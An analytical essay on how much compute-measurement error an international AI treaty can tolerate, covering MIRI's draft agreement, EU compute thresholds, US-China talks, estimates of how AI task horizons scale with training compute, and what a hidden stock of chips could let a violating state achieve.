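# How much compute-accounting error can an AI treaty tolerate?

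## Compute caps and the errors in checking them

A compute cap limits the computing power that states and companies may devote to artificial intelligence. Researchers who want governments to slow or halt the development of dangerous AI often propose treaties built around such a cap. The most capable systems have so far needed enormous amounts of computing on specialised chips, and inspectors can in principle find and count chips, though not perfectly. Suppose a treaty allows training runs of up to 10^24 arithmetic operations. If inspectors can measure a run to within 10 percent, a state could exceed the limit by a tenth without anyone knowing. If they can measure it only to within a factor of two, the state could use double the permitted amount. The people who draft and ratify the treaty must decide whether that error is acceptable, which depends on what the extra computing would make possible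 as well as on how accurate the measurements are.

### Units and definitions

The word "compute" covers both the chips that do the work and the amount of work they do. Work is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it completes per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the compute behind a model to the distance a car has travelled, and the speed of the chips to the reading on its speedometer.

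Chips differ in speed, so adding up a country's chips requires a common measure. The usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the capacity of one H100, an Nvidia chip designed for AI data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets it at 990 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format. The paper is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. The measure ignores other features that affect how well a chip trains AI, such as its memory, but Scher and colleagues judge that these matter less than raw speed.

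A training run is any computation that adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, by learning from data or from trial and error. Developers usually start with a large pre-training run on general data, followed by post-training, which adapts the resulting model to particular tasks. There is no agreement on how much of this compute to count. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, most published estimates count only the final pre-training run, not test runs or later fine-tuning, whereas the European Union's rules count everything that improves the model before release, including the generation of synthetic data. Two honest accountants could therefore report different totals for the same model without either making a measurement error.

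The number format causes a similar problem. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one, so if a treaty didn't specify the format, its parties could disagree by a factor of two. Scher and colleagues address this by counting the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

Algorithmic efficiency, the capability developers get from each operation, improves every year as they find better model designs and training methods. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls about threefold each year. A cap written in FLOP therefore permits more capable models over time, even if everyone obeys it.

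### Caps on runs and caps on countries

A treaty can limit the size of any single training run. It can also limit a country's stock of chips or the total computation those chips do in a year. A 10 percent error has very different consequences in the two cases.

If a treaty caps each training run at 10^24 FLOP, a developer who exceeds the cap by 10 percent gets a model trained on 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer could do the same with other models, but each would still be only 10 percent over the cap.

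If the treaty limited a country to 1 million H100e, to take an illustrative number, and inspectors could count chips to within 10 percent, the country could hide 100,000 H100e. At full speed, those chips would finish a 10^24 FLOP run in under three hours. In a year they could perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, three thousand times the permitted run. Real clusters work well below their peak speed, but at a third of it the run would still take less than nine hours. Inspectors also could not enforce the run cap on the hidden chips, because they cannot measure runs on hardware they do not know about.

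A percentage error in a national count means little unless we know the total. Scher and colleagues make this argument about existing chips. They say that even if inspectors tracked every new chip perfectly and the old ones became a small fraction of the world's stock, enough old chips would remain to train dangerous systems. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, addresses the hidden share of the world's chips in its Plan A.

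### The MIRI draft agreement

The draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 combines a limit on training runs with a register of chips. Under its Article IV, states would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run above 10^23. The post-training limit is lower because many models already exceed the main limit, and developers have openly released the weights of many of them. A treaty could not recall those models, but it could stop people from improving them on a large scale.

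For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a state would report the run beforehand, with the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve it in writing. (The commentary on Article IV describes "reporting but not approval" for this band, so the draft is inconsistent.) The article sets no accuracy requirement for the FLOP estimate. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no oversight.

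Article V would give each state 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100e into declared facilities open to inspection. Each state would also give a new international technical body a register of the chips and update it at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

The register makes the run limit enforceable. By the draft's figures, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, so they would take about two years to reach the banned level of 10^24. To finish in a week, a violator would have to link a hundred such clusters, which would cost around $50 million at 2025 prices. The draft forbids linking clusters this way, but the ban is only as effective as inspectors' ability to detect violations.

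Scher and colleagues would rather limit what an AI system can do, but they chose to limit training compute because nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it, and a treaty meant to prevent dangerous systems has to act before they exist. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compute is also practical to regulate because training requires it and a developer can estimate it in advance and check it afterwards. But it is an imperfect proxy for ability. More compute reliably reduces a model's prediction errors, while its practical abilities improve less smoothly and sometimes in jumps.

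The cap of 10^24 FLOP includes a safety margin below the level thought dangerous. Scher and colleagues set it below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They wanted room for algorithmic progress, but the margin also absorbs some measurement error. A state that secretly used three times the permitted compute would have matched a model that already existed. The drawback is that the cap is far below ordinary commercial practice. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and MIRI counts about 30 models above 10^25.

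Arms control has a precedent for this kind of numerical limit. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests by the United States and the Soviet Union to 150 kilotons.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their plan. They call their thresholds best guesses that need further study. They expect the cap to fail within a few years if algorithms keep improving, because the clusters worth monitoring would shrink threefold each year until ordinary consumer computers became a concern. They therefore also propose restricting AI research. A new approach to AI that needed little compute would defeat the scheme. And since states would keep their existing chips, a government that openly broke the agreement might need only a short time to build something dangerous. Scher and colleagues accept that risk so that people can keep using existing models.

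### Thresholds in law and Europe's 30 percent

Some laws already use compute thresholds, but to decide who must inform the authorities and take precautions, not to ban training above the threshold. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained on more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission's AI Office within two weeks and must assess and reduce the dangers. The Commission treats a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. MIRI's proposed ban on training runs begins at a tenth of the compute that triggers Europe's heavier duties.

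American rules have been less consistent. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first compute threshold of this kind, and President Trump revoked the order when he took office. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that defined frontier models partly by compute. In 2025 the state enacted a narrower law, SB 53, with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines with an annex that lets providers estimate training compute from either the hardware they used or the model's architecture. The estimate must be within a 30 percent error margin, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, a legal summary. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* adds that the margin applies to the reported figure. On that reading, a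 provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, under the threshold, could have used up to 1.17 × 10^25, over the threshold.

Europe's 30 percent margin is a useful reference point, but a treaty would need to set its own. The European margin allows for honest uncertainty when a company estimates its own run from its own records. A treaty inspector would be measuring someone else's activity, perhaps that of a government trying to mislead, with whatever access the treaty provides. A state that slips past a treaty's ban may also gain an advantage over its rivals, which is more serious than a company escaping some European duties for a while.

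### The diplomatic position

As of December 2026, no treaty caps compute. The United States and China lead in AI, and a cap without either of them would achieve little. They have agreed to discuss much narrower matters.

Trump and Xi decided in Beijing in May 2026 to open a government dialogue on AI. The previous official one took place in May 2024 (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). In September the two leaders named the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, and agreed on a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

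Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development. Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen later that month that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump also warned there that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

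MIRI does not expect governments to adopt its draft immediately. It sketches a path in which each country first tracks its own chips and shares limited information. The two governments would then set up secure channels between officials, disclose the hardware behind their most consequential AI systems and notify each other of major training runs. They would negotiate limits and jointly test methods of checking them only after these steps. The new incident channel resembles one part of this plan. The announced terms do not include hardware disclosure, although any count of a country's chips would start from a declared inventory.

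The United States tries to limit Chinese compute through export controls instead. AsiaOne reported that in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent. These controls may give companies a reason to hide chips long before any treaty requires them to declare what they have, which would make a first inventory less reliable.

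### From measurement error to tolerable error

The overrun factor is the compute a state used divided by the compute the treaty allowed. Exceeding the cap by 10 percent gives an overrun factor of 1.1, and using twice the allowed compute gives a factor of 2. The ratio applies to chips owned as well as FLOP used.

The largest missed overrun is the biggest overrun that a verification system may fail to notice at its stated confidence. If inspectors have a 90 percent chance of catching any run more than 1.5 times the cap, and a lower chance for anything smaller, their largest missed overrun is 1.5 at 90 percent confidence. It depends on the inspectors' instruments and access, and on the skill of the people trying to fool them.

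The tolerable error is the largest undetected overrun that would give the violator no strategically meaningful advantage. It depends on how AI capability responds to compute and on how quickly other states could react. Verification is good enough if it would catch any overrun larger than this. If it would not, negotiators can improve the measurements or lower the cap to widen the safety margin. For instance, if danger began at 10^25 FLOP and the cap were 10^24, a state could use nine times the cap in a single run and still stay below the dangerous level.

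The tolerable error depends on how much capability changes with training compute, what hidden chips could achieve before anyone noticed and responded, and how large a lead would matter. The next step is to estimate how accurately inspectors can count chips and measure their use today, work out from those errors the largest overrun the whole verification system could miss, and compare it with the tolerable error. The result then needs correcting for improvements in algorithms. The last question is whether tighter monitoring is worth its cost.

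## How much capability changes when training compute changes

How much a state gains by exceeding a compute cap depends on the capability sensitivity, which is the percentage change in a capability measure when training compute changes by 1 percent and algorithms stay the same. If the sensitivity is 0.5, exceeding the cap by 10 percent raises the measure by about 5 percent. The lower the sensitivity, the larger the accounting error a treaty can tolerate. Researchers estimate the sensitivity by comparing models that differ in little besides training compute, and their estimates depend heavily on how they measure capability.

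### Prediction error

Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Developers call the average error of these predictions the loss. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls smoothly as training compute (C) grows:

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Doubling the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), which lowers it by about 3 percent.

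In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula that separates the size of the model from the amount of data:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is a floor on the loss, since no model can predict text perfectly. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed compute budget must trade model size against data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers call a run with this balance compute-optimal. The loss formula is known as the Chinchilla formula, after the model that DeepMind trained to test it.

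By this formula, a compute-optimal run of 10^24 FLOP reaches a loss of about 1.92, and a run twice as large reaches about 1.90, an improvement of roughly 1 percent (author's calculation). If loss were a good measure of what a model can do, a treaty could ignore a twofold overrun.

Loss is a poor measure of capability because it averages over every token. Most tokens are easy to predict, and the few that decide whether a program runs or a proof holds barely affect the average. Small errors also compound over long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time finishes the task 13 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it finishes 37 percent of the time, nearly three times as often. The loss formula doesn't show how often small gains in accuracy have such large effects.

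### Task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests models on whole tasks instead. It timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, and it does better on shorter tasks and worse on longer ones.

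Time horizons grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, doubling every 196 days, or about six and a half months (METR, 2026). Growth has since sped up. In November 2026, METR extended its measurements to much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Horizons now double about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), and recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

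These trends combine the effects of larger training runs and better algorithms. Treaty drafters need to separate the two effects, because a state that breaks a compute cap gains extra compute but not better algorithms.

### The model of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, proposed a way to make the separation. They assume that a model's time horizon (Y) depends on the product of its training compute (C) and a multiplier for the quality of its algorithms (A):

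Y = F(A × C)

F can be any smooth function. The product A × C is called effective compute. Doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute.

They then assume that algorithms improve through experiments, which also need chips. If E is the compute that a developer spends on experiments, the rate of improvement is:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

This is a standard equation from the economics of innovation. The parameter β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth of algorithms is proportional to E^λ / A^β. For that growth to be steady, A^β must rise as fast as E^λ, so the growth rate of algorithms settles at λ/β times that of experimental compute.

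The next step connects horizon growth to compute growth. Write g for the capability sensitivity, with time horizon as the measure of capability. Differentiating the first equation gives:

growth of Y = g × (growth of C + growth of A)

If developers keep the split between training and experiments roughly constant, both kinds of compute grow as fast as the total. The growth of A is then λ/β times the growth of the total, so:

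growth of Y = g × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total research compute

From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and compute both grew at constant percentage rates. In the last equation, that is possible only if g is constant too. And if g is the same at every level of effective compute, F must be a power law, which gives the paper's central result:

log Y = constant + g log A + g log C

Slower growth in compute would then slow the growth of horizons in proportion, so if compute grew half as fast, horizons would too.

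The argument depends on the equation for algorithms. If algorithmic progress were speeding up for some reason unrelated to experimental compute, a steady trend in horizons could hide a falling g, because the faster progress would make up for the weaker effect of compute. Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked for direct evidence on g.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

The central equation implies that when algorithms are fixed, a plot of log horizon against log compute is a straight line, with the same slope for every set of algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. The models in each family come in several sizes but were built with nearly the same methods, so they differ mainly in compute.

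For most of the models, they estimated time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does. They fitted one slope to the resulting 30 data points, allowing each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. The slope explained 90.6 percent of the variation that remained after accounting for those levels (R-squared of 0.906).

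The fitted slope was about 0.454, so 1 percent more training compute lengthened the time horizon by about 0.45 percent, and a doubling lengthened it by about 37 percent. The same doubling lowers loss by about 1 percent under the Chinchilla formula.

The largest models did worse than a straight line predicts. One likely reason is that Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on the same amount of text, so the largest had too little data for its size and training it wasted some compute. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate each model's loss, and then the smallest amount of compute that could have reached that loss. With this adjusted compute, the R-squared rose to 0.949.

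Letting the slope vary with compute improved the fit again, to 0.972, and the slope fell as compute rose. If capability really does become less sensitive to compute, a given percentage overrun adds less capability above a high treaty cap than above a low one. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows around 2028, the constant-slope model predicts a two-year delay in AI that can do week-long tasks, and the declining-slope model predicts a seven-year delay.

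The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, including MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP. Meta reported that its largest Llama 3.1 run used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The smallest Llama 3.1 model, with the same data and a fiftieth of the parameters, would have needed slightly less than 10^24. Estimating the effect of small overruns of the MIRI cap therefore doesn't require extrapolating to untested amounts of compute, but it does require assuming that today's algorithms respond to compute as those from 2024 did.

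Whitfill and colleagues do not consider their evidence decisive. It comes from only two families, and they acknowledge that other theories could also produce a constant slope.

### One larger run, or more compute for everything

The slope of 0.454 is a fixed-algorithm sensitivity, which applies when a state enlarges a single training run and changes nothing else. A state that raises all of its research compute, and keeps it high, can also run more experiments and find better algorithms. Its horizon grows by g × (1 + λ/β) for each 1 percent of extra compute, which is a research-wide sensitivity.

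Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, based on OpenAI's record. That makes the research-wide sensitivity 0.454 × (1 + 0.95), or about 0.89, nearly twice the fixed-algorithm figure.

This may be too high, because it assumes that only chips limit research. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues also include the work of human researchers, giving labour about two-thirds of the weight and compute one-third. The research-wide sensitivity then drops to about 0.60 if a state adds chips but hires nobody. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a different model, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With that split, the figure is about 0.65.

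| What the state increases | Assumption about research | Sensitivity of time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | Algorithms fixed | 0.45 (fitted to Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) |
| All research compute | One-third of the weight on compute | 0.60 (author's calculation) |
| All research compute | 45 percent of the weight on compute | 0.65 (author's calculation) |
| All research compute | Compute is the only input | 0.89 (author's calculation) |

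The research-wide gain takes time. Whitfill and colleagues expect algorithms to catch up with a change in compute within months, because compute has been growing fast. In their equations, algorithms adjust at a speed proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute. If a treaty held that compute flat, algorithms would adjust much more slowly, and a violator might wait years for the full benefit of its extra experiments.

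The fixed-algorithm figure therefore suits a cap on individual runs, and the research-wide figures suit a cap on a country's chips. The difference between them grows with the size of the violation, which will matter when sensitivities are converted into tolerances.

### A check from growth rates

Growth rates give a rough test of the 0.454 estimate without using the Llama and Qwen data at all. The calculation here is the author's own. Rearranging the equation for horizon growth gives:

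g = growth of Y / (growth of C + growth of A)

From 2019 to 2025, a doubling time of 196 days meant that horizons grew about 3.6-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán that the compute of frontier training runs grew four- to fivefold a year. With Ho and colleagues' threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, effective compute grew about 13.5-fold a year (4.5 × 3), and in natural logarithms:

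g ≈ ln 3.6 / ln 13.5 ≈ 1.29 / 2.60 ≈ 0.50

Using a full seven months for the doubling time gives 0.46.

Whitfill and colleagues note that OpenAI's total research compute and the horizons of its models grew at nearly the same rate, which implies a research-wide sensitivity of about 1. Dividing this by 1.95 gives another estimate of the fixed-algorithm sensitivity, 0.51.

The agreement is encouraging, but the weakest input is the pace of algorithmic progress. If algorithms had improved twofold a year, g would be 0.59, and if they had improved sixfold, it would be 0.39. Whitfill and colleagues also ran the calculation in reverse, using their slope to estimate the pace of algorithmic progress. Their best estimate was 3.5-fold a year, close to Ho and colleagues' figure, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

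### The faster trend of 2026

The estimates so far use data up to 2025, when horizons doubled about every seven months. Horizons now double every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year, so something in the equation must have changed.

If training compute were still growing 4.5-fold a year and algorithms were still improving threefold, the sensitivity would have to be about 0.89, roughly twice the earlier estimate of 0.454. If the sensitivity were still 0.454, effective compute would have to be growing about 160-fold a year. With training compute growing 4.5-fold, algorithms would then be improving roughly 36-fold a year. These are the author's calculations, and the truth may lie between the two cases.

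Evidence from inside one company suggests faster algorithmic progress. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI.

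The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, not labour, limits algorithmic progress. They acknowledge that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips. This is a serious gap in their model if AI does much of the research. Their equations stop working if a software-only singularity begins. A small difference in compute could then grow into a large difference in capability, because the state with slightly better AI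 researchers would pull further ahead with each round of improvement.

Tadepalli argues that compute still matters a lot. Faster researchers have more ideas to test, so a company that gains AI researchers has a strong reason to buy more chips for experiments. Once he allows for that extra compute, AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. He concludes that the evidence supports regulations that restrict research compute. His analysis supports using a research-wide sensitivity for a national cap. AI researchers also run on chips, so a state that adds chips can add labour too. That would raise the sensitivity from 0.60 back towards 0.89, or higher if the AI researchers improve as they work.

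Changes in how developers train models may also explain part of the faster trend. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that the acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, so developers can train models by trial and error. Most of METR's tasks are of this kind, so its horizons may be growing faster than general ability.

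### Laboratories with a tenth of the compute

Some AI companies have about a tenth of the leaders' compute. A treaty's drafters can get a rough idea of how much compute affects capability by looking at how far behind those companies are.

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The essay discusses whether companies with less compute can compensate by using it more efficiently.

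Developers with less compute could invent better algorithms than the leaders, but the essay finds little reason to expect this, because experiments need compute and the leading companies pay more for talent. They could also copy the leaders' innovations. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several laboratories built their own within months. One was DeepSeek's R1, which Epoch AI estimates took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 for o1. However, the leaders can copy too, and anyone who copies still has to spend months on a new training run.

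Distillation, in which a company trains its own model on outputs from a stronger one, helps more. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. It takes little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI estimates, from patchy evidence, that distillation can make training several times more efficient, and that this probably narrows a tenfold gap but does not close it.

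Distilled models also show how much the measured effect of model size depends on the test. DeepSeek distilled R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, into smaller models, the smallest of which had 1.5 billion parameters. That model scored 83.9 percent on MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems, against 97.3 for R1. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 33.8 percent, against 71.5 for R1.

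The measured lag between Chinese and American models is consistent with a sensitivity of about 0.5 but does not prove it. With fixed algorithms and a sensitivity of 0.454, a tenfold gap in training compute makes horizons 2.8 times shorter, which is a lag of about five months at the current doubling time. If the gap covers all research compute and the sensitivity is 0.89, the lag is about eleven months. (These are the author's calculations.) Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate of four months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, warns that the lag could reach nine months as export controls tighten and American companies crack down on distillation.

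The comparison is loose, because Chinese companies do not all have exactly a tenth of their rivals' compute. They also benefit from American models, which would make their lag shorter than compute alone predicts. Federal agencies have accused six of them of training on those models, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, though analysts told her this was not the only explanation for their progress.

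A lag of a few months also does not mean that the weaker models are useless. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that almost nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but they judged that by August 2026 the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the same coding tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue soar.

A state that violates a treaty could use distillation too. With access to a stronger model, a secret training run at twice the permitted compute might produce what would otherwise take several times more compute. An inspector who measured the run's compute perfectly would still underestimate the violator's gain.

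### How well time horizons measure capability

All of the sensitivities above describe changes in METR's time horizon, so they are only as good as that measure.

Errors in estimated task lengths have little effect on the measured doubling time of horizons. METR's human times are uncertain because some tasks had few successful attempts and others had none. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, carried this uncertainty through the whole analysis. It found that a systematic error in the human times could make horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but never moved the doubling time by more than 10 percent. Sensitivity is similarly unaffected if every horizon is too long by the same factor, because the slope between compute and horizon does not change.

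A more troubling problem is that equal percentage gains in horizon may not be equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. So a model can go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The Llama and Qwen models date from 2024, when even the best models had horizons of under an hour. If some of the measurements fell between 2 and 30 minutes, the slope of 0.454 could be too high for the day-long tasks that matter for a treaty.

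METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes work difficult. In its November update, METR added some tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

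Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is large even within software. He compared estimates of METR time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the METR-based estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend predicts.

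If all real-world horizons were shorter than benchmark horizons by the same factor, the sensitivity would be unaffected, just as with the errors in human times. But Naam has evidence that the gap is widening. That could mean that the sensitivity is below 0.45 for real work, or that algorithmic gains help more on benchmarks than on the job. To tell which, researchers would have to repeat the Llama and Qwen comparison on real projects, using models that differ only in training compute.

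## What a hidden share of the world's AI chips could do

Inspectors can measure the work done on declared chips, so their measurement error limits how far a state can exceed a compute cap unnoticed. The work done on hidden chips is limited only by how many there are and how long they run before somebody finds them. A very small hidden share of the world's AI chips is enough to exceed a cap on single training runs many times over, but using hidden chips to overtake a rival's research is much harder.

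### How quickly hidden chips break a cap on runs

The compute that a group of chips delivers is a simple product:

FLOP = H100e × 9.9 × 10^14 × utilisation × seconds

Here 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second is an H100's 16-bit speed, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice. A thousand H100e at 40 percent utilisation perform about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second and reach MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. If they spend a whole year on one model, they perform 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, an overrun factor of 12.5.

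The next table repeats the calculation for other amounts and compares them with a world stock of 200 million H100e, which the AI Futures Project assumes for the start of 2029.

| Hidden chips | Share of world stock | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP | Largest overrun factor after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 H100e | 0.00004 percent | 1 year | 1 |
| 1,000 H100e | 0.0005 percent | 29 days | 12.5 |
| 10,000 H100e | 0.005 percent | 3 days | 125 |
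| 500,000 H100e | 0.25 percent | 84 minutes | about 6,200 |

(All rows are the author's calculations, at 40 percent utilisation.)

These times are on the long side, because chips run about twice as fast in 8-bit formats. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that a national project in the United States could use 27 million H100e to perform about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. At that rate, a thousand H100e would perform 10^24 FLOP in about nine days. But the chips in a single run must constantly exchange data, so a thousand chips scattered over many sites would be much slower than a thousand in one cluster.

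To rule out a banned run within a year by counting chips alone, inspectors could leave no more than about 80 of 200 million H100e unaccounted for, as the row for 80 H100e shows. No realistic inventory would be that accurate. For this reason, states would register every cluster above 16 H100e under MIRI's draft, which changes the task of enforcing the run cap from counting all chips to finding every group of linked ones.

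The problem gets worse as the world builds more chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of an earlier scenario by the AI Futures Project, projected that the world stock would grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to 100 million H100e. Inspectors who missed 1 percent of the stock would have missed 100,000 H100e at the first date and a million at the second. To keep the hidden amount at 100,000, they would have to cut their error to 0.1 percent.

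A hidden cluster that can break a low cap may still be far too small to match the leading models, though. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, which the American company xAI released in February 2025. A thousand hidden H100e would take eight years to perform that much computation. In one year, they could exceed the cap by a factor of 12.5. With the fixed-algorithm sensitivity of 0.45, this would make the time horizon about three times longer than that of a model trained at the cap. That would clearly violate the treaty, but the model would still be well behind those that companies were selling before the treaty.

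Half a million hidden H100e would perform 10^26 FLOP in six days. Run size would no longer limit a state with that many chips. It could repeatedly train models and test new methods on them while it remains undetected, so the useful comparison is between its pace of research and everyone else's.

### How research speed depends on the share of compute

Suppose that the speed of AI research grows as research compute to the power e. If a hidden project has a share f of its rival's research compute, and equals the rival in everything else, then:

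hidden project's speed / rival's speed = f^e

If e is 1, speed is proportional to compute, and a project with 1.5 percent of its rival's compute works at 1.5 percent of its rival's speed. If e is 0.5, speed grows with the square root of compute, and the same project works at 12 percent of its rival's speed, because the square root of 0.015 is about 0.12. Values below 1 are plausible because a laboratory runs its most promising experiments first, and because some experiments have to wait for the results of others however many chips are free. The exponent e corresponds to λ in the equations of Whitfill and colleagues.

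| Share of the rival's research compute | Speed if e = 1 | Speed if e = 0.7 | Speed if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 0.5 percent (200 years) | 2.5 percent (41 years) | 7 percent (14 years) |
| 1.5 percent | 1.5 percent (67 years) | 5 percent (19 years) | 12 percent (8 years) |
| 10 percent | 10 percent (10 years) | 20 percent (5 years) | 32 percent (3 years) |

The times in brackets are how long the hidden project would need to do one year of its rival's research (author's calculations). The exponent e matters most for the smallest projects. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 makes a project with a tenth of its rival's compute about three times faster, and one with half a percent 14 times faster. At that speed, a patient government might consider a project that would otherwise be hopeless.

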